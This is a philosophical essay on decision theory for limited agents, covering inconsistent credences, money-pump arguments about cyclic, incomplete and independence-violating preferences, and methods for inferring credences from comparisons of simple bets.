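One might use the bound to define a manifest inconsistency as a small one. A coherent agent cannot be very confident of every opinion in a small inconsistent set, and an agent can hold a small set in mind. The bound also seems to fit the limits of human memory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports George Miller's estimate that short-term memory holds about seven items, plus or minus two, though later work suggests as few as four. At a threshold of 0.9, an inconsistent set of opinions that fits in a person's short-term memory is a sign of incoherence.

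At most two of the three claims about the heights of Hob, Nob and Cob can be true, so coherent credences in them total at most 2. An agent with credence 0.9 in each will pay 2.70 for three bets that return at most 2, which is a Dutch book. If the lottery agent buys all ten bets at 0.90 each, she pays 9 and gets back 9, because exactly nine tickets lose. Both agents are confident in claims that cannot all be true, but only the first can be sold bets that guarantee a loss.

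But a conflict among a few opinions can be hard to find. Even a single opinion can be inconsistent, if it denies a theorem with a long proof. The derivation of the bound assumes that the agent is certain that one of its opinions is false, and a limited agent is certain of this only if it has noticed the inconsistency. Someone with credence 0.9 in each of three claims whose conflict would take a week to uncover violates the probability axioms on their strong reading, but may still be responding sensibly to the evidence, like the person who spreads credence evenly over the digits of pi.

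A conflict among many opinions can also be obvious. People can see that not every ticket can lose without inspecting a million opinions. The encyclopedia describes how people get around the limits of memory by grouping items into meaningful units, and "each ticket will lose" groups a million opinions into one. An agent who notices this conflict has nothing to correct.

A search for inconsistent confident opinions would miss some conflicts among credences. In an experiment that Stich describes, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people personality profiles. When a profile made its subject seem unlikely to be a lawyer but likely to be a Republican, people rated "Republican lawyer" as more probable than "lawyer", although every Republican lawyer is a lawyer. Credences of 0.5 in "Republican lawyer" and 0.2 in "lawyer" would fit that pattern, and both are well below a confidence threshold of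 0.9. One group judged the single categories and another judged the combined ones, so the participants did not see the two side by side. Cherniak's point about stored beliefs also applies to credences, since the conflict becomes obvious when both come to mind together.

The more beliefs an agent has, the more work it takes to search them for inconsistencies. According to the encyclopedia, Cherniak calculated that an extremely fast computer would need 20 billion years to check just 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency. The entry describes the task as checking about 1.4 × 10⁴² pairs, but that figure is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways in which 140 claims can be true or false. There are only 9,730 pairs, which a person could check in a few weeks, but more than 500 trillion sets of ten. A limited agent can therefore reasonably look for conflicts between two opinions, at least among those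 that bear on a decision, and rely on luck or a prompt to notice most other conflicts. Whether it has done enough depends on which opinions it had reason to compare, and that can't be determined from how many it has.

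## Deciding which conditions preferences must meet

An agent can have beliefs and desires and still have preferences too disordered for decision theory to describe. Requiring every axiom of expected utility would rule out such preferences, but it would also exclude agents who seem sensible. We can therefore consider the conditions one at a time, from weakest to strongest, and ask what an agent loses by violating each. The usual evidence of a loss is a money pump. A money pump proves little if the exploiter knows something the agent doesn't, so in the serious versions the agent knows every offer in advance.

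### Asymmetry and cycles

Asymmetry means that an agent who prefers A to B does not also prefer B to A. Someone who broke it would pay to swap tea for coffee and then pay to swap back. Whether anyone can break it depends on what "prefers" means. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends all the axioms of expected utility, defines preferring A to B as liking A at least as much as B but not liking B at least as much as A. Under this definition, no one can prefer A to B and B to A at once, so asymmetry needs no money-pump argument. Someone who pays for both swaps has presumably changed their mind in between.

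Cycles are possible, however. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar. The drinker can tell one lump from three and prefers three. So the drinker prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

In the familiar money pump, such a person trades round the circle and pays a fee, but the pump fails against anyone who looks ahead. Suppose the drinker has one lump and will be offered three lumps, then two, then one again for a cent. The drinker foresees accepting the last offer, so accepting the second would mean ending with one lump and a cent less. The drinker prefers three lumps to that, and so takes the first trade, refuses the second and pays nothing.

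Gustafsson fixes this by charging the fee at the start. The drinker has one lump and can pay a cent to end the offers. Otherwise the exploiter will offer two lumps and, if the drinker refuses those, three. At the last offer, the drinker would take three lumps over one. Refusing two lumps would therefore lead to three, so the drinker would take two. This means that not paying at the start would lead to two lumps. The drinker prefers one lump to two by more than a cent, and so pays to keep a coffee they could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

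Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational everywhere if they would force an agent into an irrational act in even one possible situation, so his argument applies even to someone who will never meet such an exploiter. Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *How vague can one be?*, reach the same condition without any trades. They start from the principle that if you prefer a to b and c to d, you would rather choose between a and c than between b and d. The drinker prefers one lump to two and two to three, and so would rather choose from {one, two} than from {two, three}. The drinker also prefers three to one, and so would rather choose from {one, two, three} than from {two, three, one}. These are the same set, so the principle rules out the cycle.

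### Dominance and transitivity

The next condition is to avoid any option that is worse than another in every state. Taking such an option is a sure loss even without a money pump. A slightly stronger condition, usually called dominance, requires preferring an option that is at least as good as another in every state and better in some. It matters mainly because of how it affects other faults.

Transitivity covers indifference as well as preference. A second coffee drinker cares only about taste, and so is indifferent between one lump and two, indifferent between two and three, and prefers three to one. This breaks transitivity without any cycle of strict preferences. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic pump does not touch such cases. Gustafsson had extended it to them in 2010 by replacing the three options with three gambles, here on a spinner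 with three colours:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Gamble 2 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |
| Gamble 3 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |

The drinker is indifferent between gambles 1 and 2 on red and on blue, and likes gamble 1 better on green. Dominance therefore requires the drinker to prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2. By the same reasoning, the drinker must prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1. These preferences form a cycle, and the upfront pump works on it.

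Mongin calls this the most interesting attempt so far to defend full transitivity, but it shows only that intransitive indifference and dominance are incompatible. Denying that the drinker likes one lump exactly as much as two is a better response than giving up dominance, which would be strange. Perhaps the two are too close for the drinker to form any preference, in which case dominance doesn't apply to the gambles. One of Manzini and Mariotti's representation theorems describes such an agent, who prefers a to b exactly when the utility of a exceeds that of b by more than an amount they call vagueness. If one, two and three lumps have utilities 1, 2 and 3 and the vagueness is always 1.5, the drinker prefers three lumps to one and has no other preference. Strict preference is transitive in this model but the absence of preference isn't, which seems about right for an agent with coarse senses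 or little time.

Strong acyclicity, also called Suzumura consistency, is stronger than forbidding cycles but weaker than requiring transitivity. It forbids any circle in which the agent likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one of them to the next. Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura showed that preferences meet this condition exactly when the missing comparisons can be filled in to give a complete, transitive ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that preferences can be completed in this way. Gustafsson's money pumps for strong acyclicity don't assume completeness, whereas his money pumps for full transitivity do.

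Even if someone's preferences can be completed, some ways of completing them can produce a cycle. Manzini and Mariotti imagine a person who ranks policies by fairness and uses efficiency only when fairness doesn't determine a ranking. Policy a is fairer than c, but b can't be ranked against either on fairness. Policy c is more efficient than b, and b is more efficient than a. The person therefore prefers a to c, c to b, and b to a, even though each criterion is transitive.

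None of these conditions requires an agent to have any preferences. An agent that could not compare any two options would satisfy them all, and a modeller could predict nothing about it.

### Indifference and the absence of a preference

Completeness requires a verdict on every pair of options. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports a common defence, which is that people do choose in the end. If a preference is just what the agent picks, completeness follows almost automatically. But most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one thing is better than another, and picking an option doesn't prove that the agent made such a judgement. Limited agents may also fail to reach a judgement because they run out of time or the comparison takes too much computation.

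*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) adds evidence from experimental psychology that people's stated preferences change over very short periods. Short-term change alone could be random noise around a complete ranking, but the changes also depend systematically on how the options are presented, which is harder to explain as noise.

Gustafsson replies that completeness requires only that an agent be disposed to rank any two options when it compares them. Similarly, a calculator stores a method for adding numbers, not the sum of every pair. This is a good answer to the objection that nobody could store so many preferences, but it doesn't help with an agent that compares two options and still doesn't rank them.

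Such an agent has a *preferential gap*: it neither likes A at least as much as B nor likes B at least as much as A. A gap looks like indifference, since the agent prefers neither option, but a small improvement to one option always breaks indifference and may leave a gap in place. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* gives an example of each. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills is indifferent, and would prefer either pot if it held one more bill. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may also prefer neither. If they still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg, they have a gap.

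Strictly, the test shows only that either completeness or transitivity fails. If the person's preferences are complete, the person is indifferent between the egg and the album, and also between the album and the egg with a dollar. Transitivity would then require indifference between the egg with the dollar and the egg without it, but the person prefers the egg with the dollar. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, concludes that the test cannot show incompleteness unless there is some independent reason to keep transitivity. The pumps provide such a reason for anyone who accepts their assumptions. If the preferences are complete, the three of them form a circle that strong acyclicity forbids, and replacing the indifferences with gaps removes the circle. van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, similarly argue that such cases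 threaten rational choice only if the preferences are complete.

Manzini and Mariotti suggest that preferring to put off the choice is another sign of a gap. They also give an exception, in which a man taking someone on a first date can't decide between a cheap dinner and an expensive one. He could put off the choice by picking the cinema next to a place that serves both, but he would rather commit himself now than have the question spoil the film.

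### Representing gaps with a set of utility functions

A single utility function cannot describe the owner of the egg, because it gives every option a number, and of two numbers either one is higher or they are equal. The usual solution is a set of functions. The agent prefers one option to another when every function in the set ranks it higher, and has a gap when the functions disagree. Here one function gives more weight to resale value and the other to memories:

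| | Resale value | Memories |
|---|---|---|
| A: the egg | 10 | 5 |
| A-minus: the egg, and a dollar less | 9 | 4 |
| B: the album | 4 | 8 |
| An old family watch | 6 | 6 |

Both functions rank A above A-minus, so the agent prefers A to A-minus. They disagree about A and B, and about A-minus and B, so the agent has a gap in both cases. The dollar matters to the agent, but not enough to make the two functions agree about the album.

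If two functions both rank one option above another, so does any average of them, so adding all the averages to the set changes no preferences. A set that contains all its averages is convex. Nau found in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that when completeness is dropped from a standard list of axioms for choice under uncertainty, a convex set of expected utilities represents the preferences. Those functions may value the same prize differently in different states. Ensuring that each function consists of one set of credences and one set of utilities requires a stronger axiom.

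A gap in someone's preferences can be interpreted in two ways. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) gives the example of someone who compares a career as a clarinettist with one in law and is unwilling to judge either at least as good as the other. The person's preferences may be incomplete, or it may be indeterminate what they prefer. A modeller can use the same set of functions in both cases, so the set does not determine which interpretation is correct.

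When preferences have gaps, a dominance rule must require an agent to prefer one option to another when it is better in some state and *at least as good* in every state. If the rule required only that the option be better in some state and worse in none, it could produce a cycle. Suppose gamble X gives the album less a dollar if a coin lands heads and the egg plus a dollar if it lands tails. The weaker rule ranks the album above X, because the album is better on heads and not worse on tails. It ranks X above the egg, because X is not worse on heads and better on tails. Now suppose gamble Y gives the egg less a dollar on heads and the album plus a dollar on tails. By the same reasoning, the egg ranks above Y and Y ranks above the album, which completes the cycle.

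### Trading down through a gap

The example in the table also illustrates the standard objection to incomplete preferences. The agent owns the egg, A, and someone offers the album, B, in exchange. The agent has no preference between the two and might accept. The same person then offers the egg back for the album and a dollar. Again the agent has no preference and might accept. If it accepts both trades, it ends up with A-minus when it could have kept A, although neither trade went against its preferences.

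In this pump, unlike the one for cycles, nothing forces the agent to trade. It could just as well have kept the egg or the album. An exploiter might only manage to swap an album for an egg, which is hardly exploitation. But an agent that *can* lose a dollar for nothing without ever acting against its preferences has some sort of problem.

Thornley proposes a rule that solves this problem by forbidding the agent to choose any option worse than one it has already turned down. When the agent gives up the egg for the album, it turns down A. A-minus is worse than A, so the agent keeps the album. It has no preference between the album and A-minus, so the rule doesn't make it act against any preference.

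Thornley also gives a general argument that the rule never conflicts with an agent's preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can work out how it would respond to them. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces a choice between B and C. The rule could conflict with its preferences only by forbidding B, because B is worse than A, and leaving it with C, although it prefers B to C. But then, by transitivity, C is also worse than A. An agent that looked ahead would not have given up A to reach two options that are both worse. If the agent doesn't know which offers are coming, Thornley says, a loss may reflect ignorance or poor reasoning and need not count against its preferences.

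Thornley claims more broadly that no theorem shows that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid such losses. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage include completeness among their axioms and do not concern sure losses. Dutch book theorems concern sure losses but restrict only credences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some credences that give every case a positive probability. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. The debate arose over predictions about advanced AI, since *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) held that a powerful machine that never visibly defeated its own aims would appear to humans to have coherent preferences.

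Thornley seems to be right about the theorems. The remaining arguments are the money pumps, whose conclusions depend on assumptions about how a rational agent treats its own past and future choices.

### A pump that forces the agent's hand

Gustafsson does have a pump that forces an agent with gaps to pay. The agent has the egg and knows that it will get up to four offers, ending as soon as it accepts one:

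| Offer | Result of accepting |
|---|---|
| 1 | the egg, and a dollar less |
| 2 | the egg, and two dollars less |
| 3 | the album |
| 4 | the album, and a dollar less |

An agent that refuses all four offers keeps the egg for free. The pump relies on a principle of precaution, which says that an agent should not pass up an option if going on could leave it with something worse and could not leave it with anything it prefers. At the fourth offer, the agent might rationally take the album less a dollar or keep the egg. Refusing the third offer, which is the album, therefore risks losing a dollar, and the agent does not prefer the egg to the album. So it would accept the third offer. That makes the second offer a choice between the album and the egg less two dollars, and the agent might rationally choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks losing two dollars instead of one, with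 no prospect of anything it prefers. So it accepts the first offer and pays a dollar to keep its own egg.

An agent that followed Thornley's rule would not pay. By the fourth offer, it would already have turned down the album, so it would not take the album less a dollar. By the second offer, it would already have turned down the egg less one dollar, so it would not take the egg less two dollars. It would end with the egg or the album and all its money.

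The question is therefore whether the principle of precaution is correct. Gustafsson derives it from the simpler case. Trading the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg less a dollar, is an irrational sequence, so one of the two choices must be irrational. It must be the first, because by the second choice the egg is gone and the agent has no preference between the options that remain. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent actually does later, so trading the egg for the album is irrational even if the agent then keeps the album.

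That last step is hard to accept, because an agent that is certain it will keep the album is just swapping one thing for another that it doesn't consider worse. Gustafsson answers that the derivation doesn't assume anything about what the agent expects to do. But it does assume *separability*, which means that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen from that point on. Thornley's rule depends on what the agent turned down earlier, so it can be a requirement of rationality only if separability is false.

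Gustafsson had already discussed the rule in a book, under the name "Conservative Approach", and made the objection in reply to Thornley. Once the egg is gone, it is a sunk cost, and the fact that the agent could have kept it gives no reason to reject A-minus. The wish to avoid pumps also cannot justify the rule by itself, because complete preferences would avoid them too.

The objection works against the claim that rationality *requires* the rule. But an agent may break ties however it likes, so it may still follow the rule, and Gustafsson accepts that doing so is compatible with separability as long as it isn't required. An agent that habitually breaks ties this way will not lose money. Completing its preferences instead would mean forming a judgement about the egg and the album that it has no grounds for. A modeller who wants to know whether gaps in an agent's preferences will lose it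 money should check whether it has this habit, even if rationality doesn't require it.

### Whether the rule completes the preferences

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen formalizes the rule. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable by its current preferences and chooses any that was not strictly worse than another of these plans at an earlier point. Petersen proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy strong acyclicity and it plans ahead with this rule, it never ends up with something strictly worse than it could have had. The result also covers uncertain events, and if the agent reasons backwards from its later choices, it holds even when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards. However, Petersen shows that an agent that reasons backwards with a similar rule that ignores the past can still miss out on something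 better.

John Wentworth and David Lorell take the opposite view in *Why Not Subagents?*. Wentworth had once written that an agent who won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for anchovy, need not be defeating itself, but he now holds that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies. Petersen's theorem shows that incompleteness alone doesn't imply this, because it also depends on the agent's choice rule.

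A subtler objection is that the rule protects the agent only by making it act as if its preferences were complete. Once the agent has turned down the egg, it will always choose the album over the egg less a dollar, just as if it preferred the album. Each option it turns down can settle more comparisons. A critic commenting on Petersen's article argued that the change happens all at once, since the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences favouring that plan.

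In reply, Petersen distinguishes what an agent does from what its preferences would have allowed. A hungry, thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water sets off towards the hay. Anyone can then predict where it will end up, but its preferences would also have allowed it to go to the water, unlike those of a mule that preferred hay. This is a fair description of the mule, but the critic is still right about behaviour, since someone who watches only the walk to the hay can't tell the two mules apart.

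Several fresh choices could distinguish them. Suppose that an agent chooses the egg over the album plus a dollar on one occasion, and the album over the egg plus a dollar on another. No complete and transitive ranking fits both choices, because the first would put the egg above the album and the second would put the album above the egg. But an agent that applied Thornley's rule to its whole life could not make both choices. Having turned down the album plus a dollar, it would never again take the album alone. The longer an agent remembers what it has turned down, the more it resembles an agent with complete preferences. But forgetting sooner makes it easier to exploit, because someone can sell it the album, wait, and sell back the egg for a dollar more. Limited agents do forget, so they face a real choice between these two drawbacks.

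Petersen also proves that the resemblance has limits when an agent cannot foresee all its future choices. If no new options appear, the rule settles nothing beyond what the agent's first plans already settled. If new options do appear, some choices still stay open forever. Suppose the options fall into groups, such as eggs with various sums of money and albums with various sums, and the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups. However many choices the agent faces, it can still choose freely among at least as many options as there are groups. The rule may exclude every egg option but the best and every album option but the best, but the agent can still choose either of those two.

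### Independence

The last condition is independence. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, someone prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. But they prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since either could leave them with nothing. The second pair is the first pair with the same one-in-three chance of getting nothing mixed into each option, so under independence the preference should not have changed.

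This money pump is forcing. Suppose a person has a ticket with a one-in-three chance of winning $3 million in a two-stage draw. The ticket has a two-thirds chance of surviving the first stage, and then an even chance of winning. The exploiter asks for a small fee to go away. If the person refuses and the ticket survives, the exploiter will offer $1 million for it, and the person would accept. So refusing to pay the fee gives the person a two-thirds chance of $1 million, which they like less than keeping the ticket and paying the fee. They therefore pay, although they could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers.

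To avoid the fee, the person would have to plan to refuse the million and then refuse it, against their own preference at that moment. Someone with gaps in their preferences who follows Thornley's rule never has to act against a preference in this way, so the money pump for independence is more convincing than the one for completeness. But the pump for independence works only against preferences that reverse when a third prize is mixed in. If mixing in the prize turns a preference into a gap instead, Gustafsson has to rely on completeness to exclude it.

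An agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to resist full independence. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes the principle that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. A coin toss that pays the egg or the album has an expected utility of 7 by resale value and 6.5 by memories, while the old watch in the table has 6 by both. The toss scores higher on every function in the set, so the agent prefers it to the watch, even though it prefers neither the egg nor the album to the watch. The paper proves that independence and this principle always conflict if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, and it takes this as a reason to explore a theory without independence. Neither side has a money pump to settle the matter, but a defender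 of independence could answer that the coin protects the agent against doing badly on either measure, and that no one can use the preference to take money from it.

### Preferences an agent can defend

All these conditions apply to a single set of preferences, but Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, give the agent two. A preference is *objectively* rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively* rational if others cannot convince the agent that it is wrong. They compare the first to a criminal court, which convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the second to a civil court, which has to find for one side. Objectively rational preferences will usually be incomplete, while subjectively rational ones should be complete because the agent has to act in the end.

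In the model, the agent has one utility function but several sets of credences, and the same credences determine both objectively and subjectively rational preferences. Choosing one option over another is objectively rational if the first option's expected utility is at least as high as the second's on every set of credences. It is subjectively rational if the first option's lowest expected utility across those sets is at least as high as the second's lowest.

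Daniel Ellsberg's urn shows how the two can differ. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, and each winning bet pays $100. An agent's credence in drawing black can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

| Bet on | Chance of winning | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

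Nobody can prove that either red or black is the better bet, so the agent has no objectively rational preference between them. But by the second rule, it chooses red over black, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Many people have these preferences, which violate independence because the second pair of bets is the first pair with a prize for yellow added to both.

Gustafsson has a forcing pump against this pattern too. An agent that accepts the pump's assumptions, above all separability, and can follow the reasoning will see that it is wrong and has to give up one of the two preferences. An agent that rejects separability can keep both and remain subjectively rational, as long as it is willing to plan ahead and refuse the offer it will later want to accept.

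## Inferring degrees of belief and desire from imperfect preferences

Decision theorists usually infer an agent's credences and utilities from its preferences, but the standard method works only if those preferences fit expected utility. Someone who violates independence, or who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a wedding album, may still have definite opinions about tomorrow's weather. Two recent theorems extend the method to some agents whose preferences don't fit, and each relaxes a different requirement of expected utility.

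### Reading a credence off a bet

Frank Ramsey described the standard method in 1926. Suppose Ann has a utility of 10 for a weekend by the sea next month, 3 for a cinema ticket and 0 for nothing. Somebody offers her a bet that pays the weekend if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. If she is indifferent between the bet and the cinema ticket, her credence in rain is

(3 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.3.

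The formula assumes that Ann maximises expected utility. If her credence in rain is p, the bet is worth 10p to her, which equals the value of the ticket only if p is 0.3. In general, the credence is the difference in value between the bet and the worse prize, divided by the difference in value between the better prize and the worse one. Ramsey also had a way to get the utilities from preferences without first knowing the credences, so the method needs only preferences as input.

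Now suppose Ann is cautious. In Buchak's theory of risk-weighted utility, an agent values a bet by taking the value of the worse prize and adding the extra value of the better one multiplied by some function of her credence in winning it. Suppose Ann's function squares the credence. A bet that wins her the weekend if a fair coin lands heads is then worth 0.5² × 10 = 2.5 to her, and so is the same bet on tails. Ramsey's formula therefore assigns her a credence of 0.25 in heads and 0.25 in tails, although her actual credence in each is 0.5.

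We cannot detect the mistake from her preferences between these bets and sure prizes, because an agent who had credences of 0.25 and 0.25, and multiplied them by utilities in the usual way, would value the bets as she does. Elliott makes the general point in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* that a representation theorem picks out one set of credences only if we assume a rule for combining credences with utilities. If the agent follows a different rule, the formula still produces a number, but it may not be the agent's credence.

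### Choices that expected utility cannot describe

Real people often depart from the rule. The economist Maurice Allais gave the best-known example in 1953. It consists of two choices, one between A and B and one between C and D:

| | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| D | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Some people prefer A to B and also D to C, but no utilities fit both preferences. If winning nothing has utility 0, preferring D to C means that 0.10 × u($5 million) is greater than 0.11 × u($1 million). Adding 0.89 × u($1 million) to both sides turns the left side into the expected utility of B and the right side into that of A, so the person should prefer B to A.

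Buchak thinks these preferences can be rational. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, doesn't need to decide whether she is right. If Ann has these preferences, we shouldn't conclude that she has no credences, since she presumably used her credences to decide that A was better than B.

Hardly anyone would defend the preferences in another experiment. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, asked people to choose between lotteries like these:

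| Lottery | At least $12 | At least $14 | At least $90 | At least $96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of $12, 5% of $14, 90% of $96 | 100% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% chance of $12, 5% of $90, 85% of $96 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 85% |

The upper lottery gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount, and a better chance of reaching two of them, so it *stochastically dominates* the lower one. Most subjects chose the lower one, which pays about 40 cents less on average.

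Both lotteries come from a simpler one with a 10% chance of $12 and a 90% chance of $96. The experimenter makes the better lottery by moving a 5% chance from $12 to $14, and the worse one by moving a 5% chance from $96 to $90. The worse lottery then has two large prizes and one small one, while the better lottery has two small and one large, which may be why people who glance at the prizes prefer the worse one. Bruner (2008) notes that Birnbaum and Navarrete claimed only that people systematically make this mistake with lotteries built by their recipe, not that they always do. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues (2024), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, found that the mistake persisted with such lotteries even after training.

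These subjects knew the chances, and nothing in their choice suggests that they disbelieved them. They used their credences badly, and Ramsey's method cannot distinguish this from having no credences at all.

### Advice for people who need none

The same limitation makes it hard to see how decision theory can advise anyone. Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, gives the example of a person who prefers to take an umbrella even though leaving it has higher expected utility by their own credences and utilities. A decision theorist could usefully advise them to leave it.

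But the adviser first needs to know the person's credences. If we can find them only by assuming that the person already maximises expected utility, then the theory can advise only people who, as Michael Resnik wrote in a 1987 textbook, "will already prefer what it would advise them to prefer". Everyone else either has no credences or has credences that nobody can discover.

Some philosophers accept this and say that the theory's only advice is to obey its axioms. Neth has no decisive objection to that view, but points out that it makes the theory largely irrelevant to people, who are practically certain to break some axiom. The advice is also not very specific, since someone with Allais's preferences learns that one of them has to change, but not which. It would be better to infer the person's credences from a few simple preferences that obey the axioms, then use those credences to correct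 the rest of their preferences.

### Comparing bets with the same two prizes

Leonard Savage supplied the starting point for this approach. He counted one event as likelier than another for an agent if the agent would rather stake the same prize on it. He then derived the properties of those comparisons from strong axioms about preferences in general, including one that excludes Allais's preferences. Neth proves that much weaker axioms will do, because the comparisons depend only on bets with one good and one bad prize. An agent has to meet six conditions:

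- It prefers some outcome to some other outcome.
- Which of two events it would rather bet on does not depend on the prizes. Someone who would bet one dollar on rain over snow, but two dollars on snow over rain, violates this.
- Among bets with the same good prize and the same bad prize, its preferences are complete and transitive.
- It likes the good prize for certain at least as much as any bet on it, and any such bet at least as much as the bad prize for certain.
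- If two bets both gain the same extra way of winning, which neither had before, its preference between them stays the same.
- If it prefers a bet on one event to a bet on another, it can divide the possibilities into finitely many cases, each so unlikely that adding any one of them to the less attractive bet would not change the preference.

The first five conditions hold exactly when the agent's comparisons of likelihood are complete, transitive and additive, and rank a certain event above an impossible one. Additive means that adding the same separate event to both sides of a comparison leaves the comparison unchanged. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed in 1959 that comparisons can meet all these requirements even when no probabilities fit them. The sixth condition rules out such cases.

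Savage defended the sixth condition with an example about coin tosses. Suppose someone thinks rain slightly more likely than snow, say 0.30 against 0.29. Ten tosses of a coin have 1,024 possible sequences. If the coin is fair, each has a probability of about 0.001, so "snow, or this particular sequence" is still less likely than rain. If the difference were smaller, enough additional tosses would give the same result. The coin need not be fair, provided that enough tosses make every sequence sufficiently unlikely.

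Counting equally likely outcomes gives the probability. If Ann doesn't care which of a spinner's ten sectors carries the prize, she considers them equally likely. She then chooses between winning the weekend if it rains and winning it if the spinner stops on any of a given number of sectors. She chooses rain over three sectors, but four sectors over rain. Rain is therefore at least as likely for her as three sectors out of ten but less likely than four, so the first estimate of her credence is 3/10.

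| Equally likely cells | Most cells that rain is at least as likely as | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 36 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 367 | 0.367 |

Each estimate is too low by less than one cell, and Ann's credence is the number that the estimates approach. The method is like measuring the area of an irregular shape by counting squares on finer and finer grids. Neth proves that only one probability function fits all of Ann's comparisons.

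The theorem needs an infinite set of possible states to guarantee a division into any number of equal cells, but a practical measurement needs much less. Once Ann has accepted ten cells as equally likely, an interviewer can find the right number of cells with at most four questions by repeatedly halving the range. With a thousand cells, ten questions are enough, though it would take far longer to check that she considers all the cells equally likely.

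This is a subjective version of Pierre-Simon Laplace's definition of probability as the share of equally possible cases in which something happens. Critics called Laplace's definition circular, because "equally possible" seems to mean "equally probable". Here the cases are equal because Ann is indifferent between betting on them, which an observer can check before assigning any probabilities.

### What these comparisons tolerate

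The method gives the right answer for the cautious Ann. Squaring her credences lowers the value of her bets but does not change their order, so she still prefers the bet on the more likely event. Either heads or tails must happen, and she is indifferent between betting on one and betting on the other, so her credence in each is 0.5. Ramsey's formula gave 0.25 because it compared a bet with a sure prize, and that comparison also depends on her attitude to risk.

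The conditions concern only bets with two prizes. Allais's preferences don't violate them, because B has three prizes, and neither does choosing the worse of Birnbaum and Navarrete's lotteries, which both have three. For more complicated options, the conditions don't even require transitive preferences. An agent may also be unable to compare a career as a doctor with one as a rock star, or two investment portfolios whose returns are too complicated to work out. It may rank just one pair of outcomes and find every other pair incomparable.

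The adviser can now say something useful. In an example from Neth, a marble is about to come out of an urn of red, yellow and black marbles, and Ann would rather win a dollar on red than on black. She therefore thinks red is likelier. She then has to choose between two more complicated bets:

| | Red | Yellow | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | $1 | $2 | $0 |
| Second bet | $0 | $2 | $1 |

The first bet stochastically dominates the second by her own credences, so she should choose the first if she prefers more money to less. The six conditions allow her to prefer the second, so this advice could change what she does. In this case the adviser needs to know only how she ranks the prizes. For most decisions an adviser would also need her utilities, and perhaps her attitude to risk, and the theorem provides neither.

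### What they still demand

The requirements on comparisons of likelihood are still strong. Someone may have an opinion about life on Mars and another about rain tomorrow without having any opinion about which is more likely. *The Savage theorem and the Ellsberg paradox* answers a similar worry by pointing out that people choose between bets when they have to, but this reply has the weakness already noted for preferences in general. Neth does not apply the theorem to such people or to anyone whose credences are not additive.

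The usual choices in Ellsberg's urn also violate the conditions, because adding yellow to both bets reverses the preference. A gambler who likes thrills might prefer a bet on a prize to having it for certain. This gambler surely has credences, since the uncertainty makes the bet exciting, but the method cannot measure them. No method that represents likelihood by probabilities could do better using the same comparisons, because the conditions on them are necessary as well as sufficient.

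Whether the theorem excludes the walker with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain depends on their other opinions. Suppose they also have credence 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails, and bet accordingly. They then prefer a bet on rain to a bet on heads, and a bet on no rain to a bet on tails. Bets on rain and on heads both win if it rains and the coin lands heads, so the first preference amounts to preferring a bet on "rain and tails" to a bet on "no rain and heads". Bets on no rain and on tails both win if it stays dry and the coin lands tails, so the second amounts to the opposite preference. No probabilities can therefore fit both.

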